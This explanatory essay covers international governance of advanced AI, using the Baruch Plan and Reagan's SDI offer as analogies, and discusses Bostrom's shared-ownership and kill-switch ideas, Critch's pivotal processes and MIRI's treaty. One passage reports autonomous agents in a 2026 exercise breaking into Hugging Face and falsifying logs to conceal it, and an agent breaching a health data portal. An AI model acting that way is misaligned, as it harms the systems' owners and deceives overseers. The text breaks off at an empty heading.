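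The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the competition to build AGI is a suicide race. He argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so everyone, including the entente, would lose if anyone finished the race. He proposed that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, which would permit useful AI tools but keep out systems that nobody could control. He thought both governments would want such standards for their own protection, even if they didn't trust each other.

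Tegmark's objection is very strong if alignment remains unsolved, because the coalition would then have no benefits to distribute. If the coalition built an AI that obeyed it, his main objection would no longer apply, but other countries would still have to worry about how the coalition would use the AI.

Amodei paid more attention to this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He still wanted democracies to stay ahead and to deny China advanced chips, but he warned that democratic governments and AI companies might also abuse powerful AI. He called for firm limits on using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda within democracies. Such limits could protect the coalition's own citizens, but they would do less to reassure Beijing, which has more to fear from the coalition's military.

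### Letting rivals buy in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a plan to let rivals own part of the leading company before anyone knows how much it will be worth. In one version, a single American company sells shares all over the world. Foreign governments can buy them, even those of strategic rivals, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government can still regulate the company and halt unsafe work, but it promises not to nationalise the company, confiscate its profits through taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom considers this an idealised form of the status quo and says he doesn't have great confidence in it.

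A large shareholding might bring little control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others 10 and others 1,000, and the company may reserve those with more votes for its founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose that out of every 1,000 shares, 800 carry one vote, 150 carry 10 and 50 carry 1,000. A government with 200 of the one-vote shares would receive 20% of the profits but cast less than 0.4% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely.

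Other shareholders' self-interest would give foreign shareholders some protection. If politicians, pension funds and wealthy families had invested in the company, they would have reason to oppose a government that seized foreigners' shares, because it might take theirs next. Bostrom also suggests that ownership would be less unequal than under an American national project. On a scale where 0 means everyone owns an equal share and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and a national project at 0.96. Being more equal than a national project is a low standard, because such a project would exclude almost 96% of the world's people.

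Bostrom doesn't think the present level of foreign participation is nearly enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. They would still fear that Washington might refuse to sell them its most capable AI, and dividends would do little to make up for military weakness. But investment might make them race less urgently, and it could be the deciding factor if racing had become obviously suicidal.

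The protection would be much weaker if the company's AI gave its owner or government a decisive strategic advantage. Governments usually respect property partly because they need the cooperation of investors, officials and soldiers. Bostrom recognises that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work, and a government that no longer needed these people could ignore their objections. He intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

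### Guarantees that a rival could enforce

Bostrom also considers ways to give foreign countries a physical hold over the company. The company could place data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its word. It could also fit its data centres with remote kill-switches. These would work much like Buterin's signature scheme, except that participating countries would hold the keys and the computers would run only as long as enough countries sent messages. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent, but five could not.

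A rival would therefore need five partners to enforce a promise. If each country could stop the computers alone, the rival would be safer, but any member could demand concessions by threatening to stop them. The switches would also have to cover all the important computers, because a leader that secretly built another data centre could keep its AI running there. Even then, a superintelligence might find a way around the switches.

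Verification could expose such a data centre or reveal that the leader was hiding profits, which would help while the rival could still respond. Once the leader had a decisive strategic advantage, the rival would have no power to enforce the promise, even if inspectors found that the leader had broken it.

Staged transfers work better if power shifts slowly. Suppose the amount the rival can secure falls from 30 units to 2 in four equal steps, and the leader pays it 7 units before each step. After the first step, the rival has received 7 and could still secure another 23. If the leader then refuses to pay, the rival can resist before losing anything more. But the arrangement fails if a sudden advance in AI takes the leader through all four steps at once, or if the leader can later take back the 28 units. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could take back money or chips, though it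 couldn't undo a vaccination.

The most promising use of these safeguards is to prevent any country from gaining a decisive strategic advantage alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project with a monopoly on AGI, partly to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, an international satellite consortium in which members' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it. Several countries would share control before the AI became powerful, so none would have to trust a promise from a country that was already overwhelmingly strong.

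A member could still seize a joint project, and if the project had a complete monopoly, no other project could resist that member. A joint project would also be hard to set up. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing satellite system, Intersputnik. He thinks it very unlikely that the United States and China would now close their own AI projects in favour of a joint one.

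### When the rival gains more

Even a completely trustworthy offer might fail if it benefited the leader more than the rival. Suppose two states have 100 units of wealth each, and a deal would raise the leader's wealth to 400 and the rival's to 200. The rival's wealth would double, but it would go from being as rich as the leader to half as rich.

Whether the rival should accept depends partly on how much being richer would help the leader win a war. Suppose the two states will later fight a war that does no damage and whose winner takes everything. Without the deal, each state has 100 units and an even chance of winning all 200, so the rival expects 100. With the deal, the rival has 200 units and the leader has 400. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, the rival has a one-in-three chance of winning all 600 and expects 200, so it should accept. But if being twice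 as rich makes the leader eight times as likely to win, the rival has a one-in-nine chance and expects only about 67, so it should refuse even though the deal would double its wealth.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), the political scientist Robert Powell similarly argued that states worry about relative gains when a rival could profitably use those gains against them, and worry less when war would do the attacker more harm than good. On this view, concern about relative gains is largely another form of the commitment problem, because a rival that could be sure the leader would never attack could accept the smaller share. Strong defences might therefore make sharing easier, while a technology that made a quick victory likely would make it harder.

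Some states and leaders also want to be first for its own sake. No guarantee against attack would satisfy them, and economic growth wouldn't either, since only one country can be the richest.

### Abundance and the price of a promise

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, hopes that AI will create so much wealth that cooperation becomes far more attractive than victory. He calls such a future "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement. If AI could make everyone enormously richer, an actor with a secure share would have little to gain and much to lose by fighting for the rest.

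Suppose two states have 50 units of wealth each and value every doubling of their wealth equally. One considers trying to take everything, but failure would leave it with 25. Without economic growth, success would double its wealth and failure would halve it, so it should try if its chance of success is above 50%. Now suppose AI would multiply total wealth by 1,000 under peace or after a victory, but a failed attempt would still leave the attacker with 25. A peaceful half share is worth about ten doublings, and victory adds only one more. The state should attack only if its chance of success is above about 92%.

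That would be a considerable improvement between roughly equal states. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be 99% sure of success, and it would still attack unless wealth grew by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹.

Abundance may help more after the leader has won, because the leader can then give away a lot while losing little. If the winner had 100,000 units and gave a tenth to the defeated state, the winner would lose about 0.15 of a doubling, while the defeated state would go from 25 units to 10,000, a gain of more than eight doublings. In Bostrom's example, a slightly generous person who owns 1,000 galaxies donates 0.1% of them, which is enough to give every human being about ten solar systems.

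He doubts that this prospect would comfort many people beforehand. It might seem unreal to them, and even people who are generous now might change once they had such power. Still, it means that a very small amount of goodwill could be enough to make the losers rich. It might not make them secure, because a leader could give them food, medicine and energy while sacrificing almost nothing, yet refuse them anything they could use to enforce the agreement.

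## How did the Soviet Union answer American offers to share?

The United States twice offered to share a powerful technology with the Soviet Union, which refused both times. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed to hand them over to an international authority that would control atomic energy everywhere. The joint project with a monopoly on AGI that Forethought describes is a similar idea. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles, much as a leader in AI might offer its rivals a shield.

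### From Bohr to Baruch

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the first offer for lessons about technologies such as AI. In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin negotiating. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, argued for international control because they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

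In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first exchange basic science, then admit inspectors while gradually sharing more secret knowledge. In the final step, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

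The most detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, was largely the work of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone would fail because inspectors would have to find bomb work hidden among legitimate mines and reactors. So they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still run power plants on fuel that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for weapons.

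The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the agreement broke down. Bostrom's suggestion of placing an AI company's data centres abroad works in much the same way. But the United States would keep making bombs until the Authority existed. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory says the report relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so it depended on the two countries getting along.

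### Inspection first, disarmament last

The American government chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and he changed it considerably. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His version left most mining and refining to private industry and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. No country could veto the punishment, although the Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, could veto other serious measures against itself.

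Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would reveal secrets at once, while the United States would give up little until later and could abandon the plan halfway and lose little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union would lose 20 units of security from the survey, because American bombers would learn where to aim, and would later gain 50 from American disarmament. It should agree only if it thinks the United States is at least 40% likely to disarm. In 1946 the Soviet Union was also only a few years from building its own bomb, which made refusal more attractive.

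Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Suppose the United States would lose 50 units by disarming and gain 60 if the Soviet Union kept a promise never to build a bomb. The United States would need to be about 83% sure of that promise to break even. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the plan completely unacceptable to the Americans, and say historians think the Soviet Union proposed it for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

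The two sides argued most publicly about the veto, which probably mattered much less than the order of steps. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if the agreement collapsed, the only real punishment would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rule.

The commission approved Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko thought the plan violated the UN Charter and was expected to oppose it in the Security Council. The abstentions were understood as an effective veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs throughout the negotiations, and the world's stock of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

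### Did the Americans mean it?

The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study for Congress, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the opposite view, that Baruch deliberately designed it as propaganda. They suggest that Baruch may instead have wanted to be more than a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated, and to keep the nuclear industry in private hands.

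Part of the disagreement is about whose sincerity counts. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report seems to have been a sincere attempt at a workable plan. By mid-1946, though, the administration had given up hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. A Soviet official who correctly judged Oppenheimer to be sincere could still have been right to distrust the offer.

It is also unclear whether the Soviet leaders wanted a better offer. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the negotiations "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

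An offer would probably have had to come earlier to be believable. The one Bohr proposed would have reached Stalin while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. Soviet spies had already reported on the bomb project, so telling Stalin would have given away little and might have shown some good faith. By the time Baruch spoke, the two countries had spent months arguing over a Soviet spy ring and the Soviet failure to withdraw from Iran on time.

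The United States could also have given something up first without disarming completely. It might have stopped making bombs during the negotiations, or dismantled a few each time inspectors entered another part of the Soviet Union. The State Department's plan of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, so the order wasn't fixed. Smaller exchanges would have reduced the loss to either side if the other cheated, but not eliminated it, because the Americans would still have known where the Soviet mines were.

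The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to give up much more than the United States at the start, so the Soviets had reason to refuse even if they were willing to give up some sovereignty. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. That may be true, but the Baruch Plan is poor evidence for it.

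### Why a shield looked like preparation for war

In March 1983 Reagan announced in a televised speech that American scientists would try to develop defences against nuclear missiles. The effort became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Reagan found it barbaric that his country's only protection was a threat to slaughter Soviet civilians. But a shield can also help an attacker, and Reagan's language that year did little to reassure the Soviets. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, recall that he had likened the Soviet Union to an "evil empire".

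Suppose each side had 5,000 missile warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 95% of the victim's before it could fire them, leaving 250. If the attacker had a shield that stopped 90% of incoming warheads, only 25 would get through. But if the other side fired all its warheads first, 500 would get through the same shield, enough to destroy the country. An imperfect shield is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first.

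Reducing the arsenals would make this problem worse before making it better. If each side had only 500 warheads, two or three would get through in retaliation. If neither side had any, neither could strike, and there would be nothing to shoot down. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, argued about the years in between, which would be the most dangerous.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited both countries' defences partly for this reason. Reagan offered to share SDI when he first met Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev feared that the system would let the United States strike first and didn't find the offer credible. Reagan followed the meeting with a handwritten letter repeating his hope of eliminating nuclear weapons, and made a more detailed proposal in a letter of 25 July 1986.

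### Milk factories

The two leaders met again in Reykjavik that October. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of the 11th records Reagan explaining the July proposal. He acknowledged Gorbachev's fear that the United States might strike first and use its defences to block retaliation, but said it had neither the ability nor the intention to do so. To address this fear, he proposed immediately signing a treaty that would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles and commit the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense".

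Reagan also said that after the Second World War the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could have dictated to the whole world, but had offered to turn them over to international control. His description of this offer, the Baruch Plan, was generous to the United States, because the plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets first. Gorbachev didn't dispute this account and moved on to his next question.

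Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously, because the United States wouldn't give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said sharing advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution, and it would not happen". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others wouldn't receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

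The argument about milk factories was a good one. The United States had refused to sell them, even though it would have risked very little by doing so. Sharing a missile defence would be far riskier, because an engineer who knew exactly how it worked might also know how to defeat it.

The next morning Reagan gave a better reason to believe him. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session, he said the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", since the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. He proposed a treaty to make the promise binding. But a country that wanted an advantage could still supply an older version or deliver it late.

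In the final session, Reagan and Gorbachev argued over what missile-defence work the United States could do while the missiles were being eliminated. The Soviet record, translated in FBIS's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks Part 4* (1993), shows them agreeing to halve their strategic weapons in five years and discussing how to eliminate the rest in another five. Gorbachev wanted SDI research to stay in the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan wanted to do any testing the ABM Treaty permitted and to be free to deploy defences afterwards. The two countries disagreed about what the treaty permitted. Reagan offered to give the Soviet Union the results of the research.

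Reagan couldn't see why anyone would object to a defence once the missiles were gone. He regarded it as insurance in case somebody secretly built more. Gorbachev asked why he should accept it in advance when nobody knew the consequences. He said there could be no single winner, and that if one side lost, its behaviour would make the agreement collapse. The two leaders parted without a deal.

Reagan and Gorbachev gave the public different accounts. In his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan called his offer "the most sweeping and generous arms control proposal in history". Gorbachev said that Washington was seeking military superiority through SDI (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

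Fear of a first strike may not fully explain Gorbachev's refusal. He told Reagan that SDI didn't worry him militarily and the Soviet Union would respond with something different and cheaper. He was more concerned about persuading his own people and allies to disarm while the United States dismantled the ABM Treaty. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that his scientists had already told him extra warheads and decoys could overwhelm the defence. So he may have doubted the shield would work and also objected to being asked to trust the country building it.

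### Doubts in Washington

The offer was still official policy on 22 October, when the US State Department told American negotiators in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) that the proposal in Reagan's July letter "remains on the table". Savranskaya and Blanton describe Reagan as apparently sincere about sharing, but they think the military and foreign policy establishment would have opposed him fiercely if Gorbachev had accepted.

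The Soviets could see signs of this. A collection of translated articles from DTIC, an American military archive, lists a piece in the Soviet newspaper Izvestiya on 20 October headlined "Reagan 'Corrected' by Poindexter on SDI Sharing". A correction from John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, so soon after the summit would have given Moscow another reason for doubt, although a Soviet newspaper had reason to exaggerate it.

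Reagan's officials also resisted the rest of the package. A presidential directive of 3 November kept the aim of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what Reagan had said in Reykjavik about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then warned that giving up the missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. Even if Gorbachev believed everything Reagan said, he might have doubted that Reagan's government would carry it out.

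### What Reagan could have done

Reagan would not be in office to keep his promise, because his presidency would end in January 1989 and the United States wouldn't deploy the defence until at least 1996. If each of the next three administrations had an 80% chance of honouring the promise, the chance that all three would do so would have been 51%. A treaty might have improved those odds, but either country could leave the ABM Treaty with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002.

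Inspection could have helped with the missiles, since inspectors can count them as workers destroy them. Gorbachev said the Soviets would want verification "three times more" than the Americans once disarmament began. But nobody could have verified the sharing itself, because inspectors can't easily establish that a laboratory has handed over everything its researchers know. Gorbachev said that laboratory research was impossible to monitor.

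Reagan might have done better to share something smaller immediately. Lifting the restrictions on oil-drilling equipment would have removed Gorbachev's best example of American unwillingness to share. It would have been only weak evidence that the United States would share missile defence, since the stakes were so much lower, but refusing to sell the equipment was evidence that it would not.

Reagan could also have accepted the laboratory limit. Jack Matlock, an adviser who was at the summit, later argued that it would have had little effect on research at such an early stage. If Matlock was right, the United States could have given up very little in exchange for a large reduction in the weapons aimed at it. Gorbachev too may have asked for more than he needed. By 30 October, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, he had largely accepted Reagan's position on SDI research and was ready to allow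 tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. By then the chance had passed, with the Iran-Contra scandal about to weaken Reagan and remove Poindexter.

Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had "pocketed" the offer. The Americans would have had to deliver or admit that they wouldn't, while public opinion in both countries and in Europe strongly favoured the deal. A rival that doubts an AI leader's promise could likewise test it by accepting. The rival would risk little if the leader had to share before the rival gave anything up. Gorbachev would have risked a lot in 1986, because sharing was tied to eliminating the missiles on which Soviet security depended.

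### Where AI differs from the bomb

The American government owned the atomic bomb in 1946, so it could offer to give the bomb away. Private companies are building the most capable AI, so a president who promised to share it with China would have to buy it, seize it, or persuade the companies to cooperate. The companies might resist more effectively than Reagan's generals. A company could also promise to share its AI, but its government might forbid it to deliver, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

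Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on controlling uranium, which comes out of mines that inspectors can find. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the supply of advanced chips, but someone with enough chips could run a stolen model without training it again. A leader that promised to destroy a dangerous model could delete it in front of inspectors and keep another copy. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons.

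A shared model, like other knowledge, is hard to take back, but it might soon be worth little. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and they see no obvious point at which AI would likewise stop adding much. A country with a few hundred well-hidden missiles doesn't need the newest design, but one with last year's AI might be helpless against this year's, so the leader would have to keep sharing.

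People also disagree much more about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that atomic bombs could destroy cities, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this shared fear helped a radical plan become official policy. They describe the accident risks from AI as more "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". A government that doesn't believe in those risks will probably see an offer to share AI in return for restraint as an attempt to keep it behind.

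If both governments did believe in the risks, they might find agreement easier than the superpowers did. The Soviet Union had little reason to fear its own bomb, so it wanted one as soon as possible. Governments that feared their own AI would want limits for their own protection, as Tegmark argued. Zaidi and Dafoe add that American and Soviet interests were more opposed than those of today's great powers because the two systems were incompatible. They also argue that a single large shock could have changed the outcome in 1946. The Soviet refusal is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse a similar offer about AI.

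The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and five years later a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began to apply partial controls. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that such partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a monopoly. It probably is, but the world could survive nine countries getting the bomb because none of those bombs could start a war by itself. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, partial controls that let one careless project through would fail completely.

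## Can many actors make the change together?

Partial controls might be enough if many governments and companies each added their own until no careless project could get through. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022) proposed trying to end the danger this way, through a "pivotal process."

### An immune system built in parts

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AIs. A single institution could impose this on everyone, or companies could design and build the emitters and governments could install them on their own territory. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a system would end the danger, but acknowledged that it would need many more details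 and improvements.

He argues that a process is safer because it can happen piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. If the first country to install emitters found that they went off by mistake, other countries could wait for a better design. He also thinks a process is easier, despite the extra coordination, because nobody has to pursue a solitary plan that frightens competitors. Such a plan should also worry the laboratory's own chief executive, because staff who would invade other people's property for the greater good might leave with a thumb drive and use an AI against their employer.

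Critch claims that this is safer and more practical to attempt than a single act, but he doesn't predict that humanity will manage any of it.

### What happens to countries that refuse?

Yudkowsky replied by asking about the "global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. A plan sounds gentler when its details are vague, and nobody can tell whether it is gentler until its author supplies them.

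He is right about the example. If the immune system left out one country, a reckless developer could work there, so the system would need every government's agreement or force against those that refused. An engineer in the same discussion asked what an American system would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia. The system would probably have to launch something very like a missile to send a pulse that far.

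But the reply doesn't show that a process would need as much force as an act. A laboratory that burned the world's GPUs would coerce their owners in every country. If 150 countries installed emitters on their own territory, the coalition would have to coerce at most the 45 or so that remained. The process also wouldn't have to lead to a dictatorship, because each member could keep control of its own emitters. Yudkowsky's demand for detail is harder to answer. Another commenter pointed out that it is at least clear why the world is safe if nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, and that nobody had described a process with an equally clear result.

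Some of the missing detail is technical. The engineer sketched a system in which many computers inspect internet traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to an isolated supervisor, and a person reviews the evidence before anyone fires. A hacker would struggle to do more than forge or suppress an alert. But the system could fail without being hacked if it didn't recognise a rogue AI. The other participant in this exchange thought the designers would have four options, all bad. A crude detector would shut down innocent computers if it fired readily and miss rogue AIs if it didn't. A precise detector would become obsolete without updates, but a rogue AI could attack the people who wrote them.

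A network that watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year would still target a thousand harmless ones, some of them presumably in hospitals. Each government would therefore want its own officials to approve any pulse on its territory, and a rogue AI could look for the country whose officials were slowest to respond.

### Do many small changes add up?

One participant in the 2022 discussions thought the search for a pivotal act was a mistake, because people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic acts. Engineers make nuclear plants safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence that keep one failure from causing another, even though armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on whether AI will develop smoothly,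 similarly contrasts pivotal acts with "steering forces". For example, if aligned AIs also worked better, the profit motive would steer developers towards alignment without anyone compelling them. The essay adds that smooth development would not guarantee safety.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that AGI would be a new kind of event with its own causes, and that nobody could use a general rule that heroic acts rarely matter to recognize an exception. He also worried that a plan with many participants would have more points of failure, and that committees would slow down the most careful projects. He compared this slowdown to American regulators blocking Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented any harm from bad tests but did much more harm by leaving people without tests. In the same way, a committee could make a careful laboratory less likely to destroy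 the world while making it more likely that somebody else would.

The value of a partial success depends on the risk from each project. Suppose ten projects each carry an independent 5% risk of extinction, and a process stops seven of them. The chance of survival rises from 60% to 86%, so each country or company that joins helps substantially. If each project carries a 90% risk, stopping seven leaves only a 0.1% chance of survival, and a process must stop all ten to be worth much. People who share Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk therefore have good reason to dismiss gradual improvements, even if such improvements usually work for nuclear plants.

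Bensinger and the critic of heroic acts did not settle the matter. The critic gave planned pivotal acts about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, while Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance of being what saves the future, if anything does. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that a pivotal act would be necessary should want people to be able to discuss one openly.

A process also has to succeed before a laboratory has an aligned AGI. One commenter argued that the laboratory would then ask the AGI whether to act alone or with others, so the laboratory's earlier attitude would hardly matter. Someone replied that a process could succeed before that point by ensuring that nobody built an autonomous AGI until somebody had solved alignment. The commenter accepted this but thought a Manhattan Project for alignment was much more likely to succeed.

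### Would a frightening demonstration bring help?

Critch expected companies' early demonstrations to bring outside help before the deadline. Wentworth objected that frightening demonstrations and plenty of regulatory ideas had not gotten gain-of-function research banned. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned first, since such a ban should be vastly simpler.

The record on gain-of-function research is a little better than this suggests. The American government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and resumed in 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous experiments. Laboratories with other sources of money could continue. These halts show that a government can react to a demonstrated danger, but may do so years late and then reverse its decision.

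One commenter argued that governments might take AI more seriously than a pandemic, because an AI able to overthrow a government would threaten states directly, while a pathogen mainly threatens individuals. Another replied that Covid had greatly strained both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do worse. About a year after making his objection, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for it because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though he still didn't expect a ban.

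Events in 2026 tested Critch's prediction more directly. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to conceal it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents made the danger much easier to see, though nobody staged them to persuade officials. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The agreement gives Critch some support, although the incidents may not have caused it. It also supports Wentworth, because warning a rival about an accident is a much smaller step than stopping anyone's project.

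### A plan that several parties could check

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has proposed a technical plan for several parties to use together. Scientists, with help from AIs, would build a detailed mathematical model of the world. Representatives of different groups would then state which outcomes they wanted and which they ruled out, and bargain over the rest. An AI would look for a course of action and a proof that, according to the model, this course of action would stay within the agreed limits.

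The plan appeals to rivals because each could check the proof on its own computers, without trusting the AI or one another. But the proof can only be as good as the model, and a model detailed enough to cover the whole world might take too long to build or leave out something that turned out to matter. The parties could also agree to use force against people who had taken no part in the bargaining. Those people wouldn't have consented to the agreement, even though the plan would make it easier to check.

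### MIRI's treaty

MIRI's 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, supplies much of the detail that Yudkowsky had found missing from Critch's example. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. They would also move every cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

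The two limits work together because sixteen H100s, running continuously at typical efficiency, would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. An unmonitored cluster would therefore be nearly useless for forbidden training. But a hundred such clusters would need less than three weeks if their owner could combine them efficiently, so members would also track where chips go after they leave the factory.

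Better algorithms would weaken the limits. If researchers tripled the efficiency of training each year, after three years a permitted run could match one that once needed 27 times as much computing, which is more than GPT-4 used. MIRI therefore proposes to ban some research as well. This ban would be much harder to verify than the controls on chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Members would have to rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

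If a non-member country carried on, members could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to force against its AI facilities. MIRI is therefore now openly proposing a change that many actors would make together, with coercion for those who refuse. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's reply to Critch, which objected to hiding the coercion more than to using it. But the proposal also concedes something to Critch, because states would enforce the treaty and no laboratory would have to seize the power to do so. MIRI admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

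### What companies promised in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would embed outside evaluators, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed and pledged that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

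This resembles the beginning of a pivotal process, since one company took a step and a competitor matched it. But it was the easiest step, because a company that admits evaluators can continue at full speed, whereas one that slows down may lose its lead. Evaluators could still make slowing down easier, because they could independently confirm that a company had kept its promise to do so. But they can confirm only what the company lets them see. Neither pledge binds a company that changes its mind, as Anthropic did about its earlier promise to pause, and Musk's endorsement did not commit xAI to anything.

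ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own delay of a model as evidence. If Meta's competitors slowed down, Meta would be well placed to catch up.

Two weeks later Meta did sign a weaker agreement. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes an accord between Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, under which the companies accept internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor can usefully check whether a company follows its own procedures, but those procedures may let it develop AI as fast as it likes. No Chinese company signed, and a company that stays out faces no penalty.

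### Washington and Beijing

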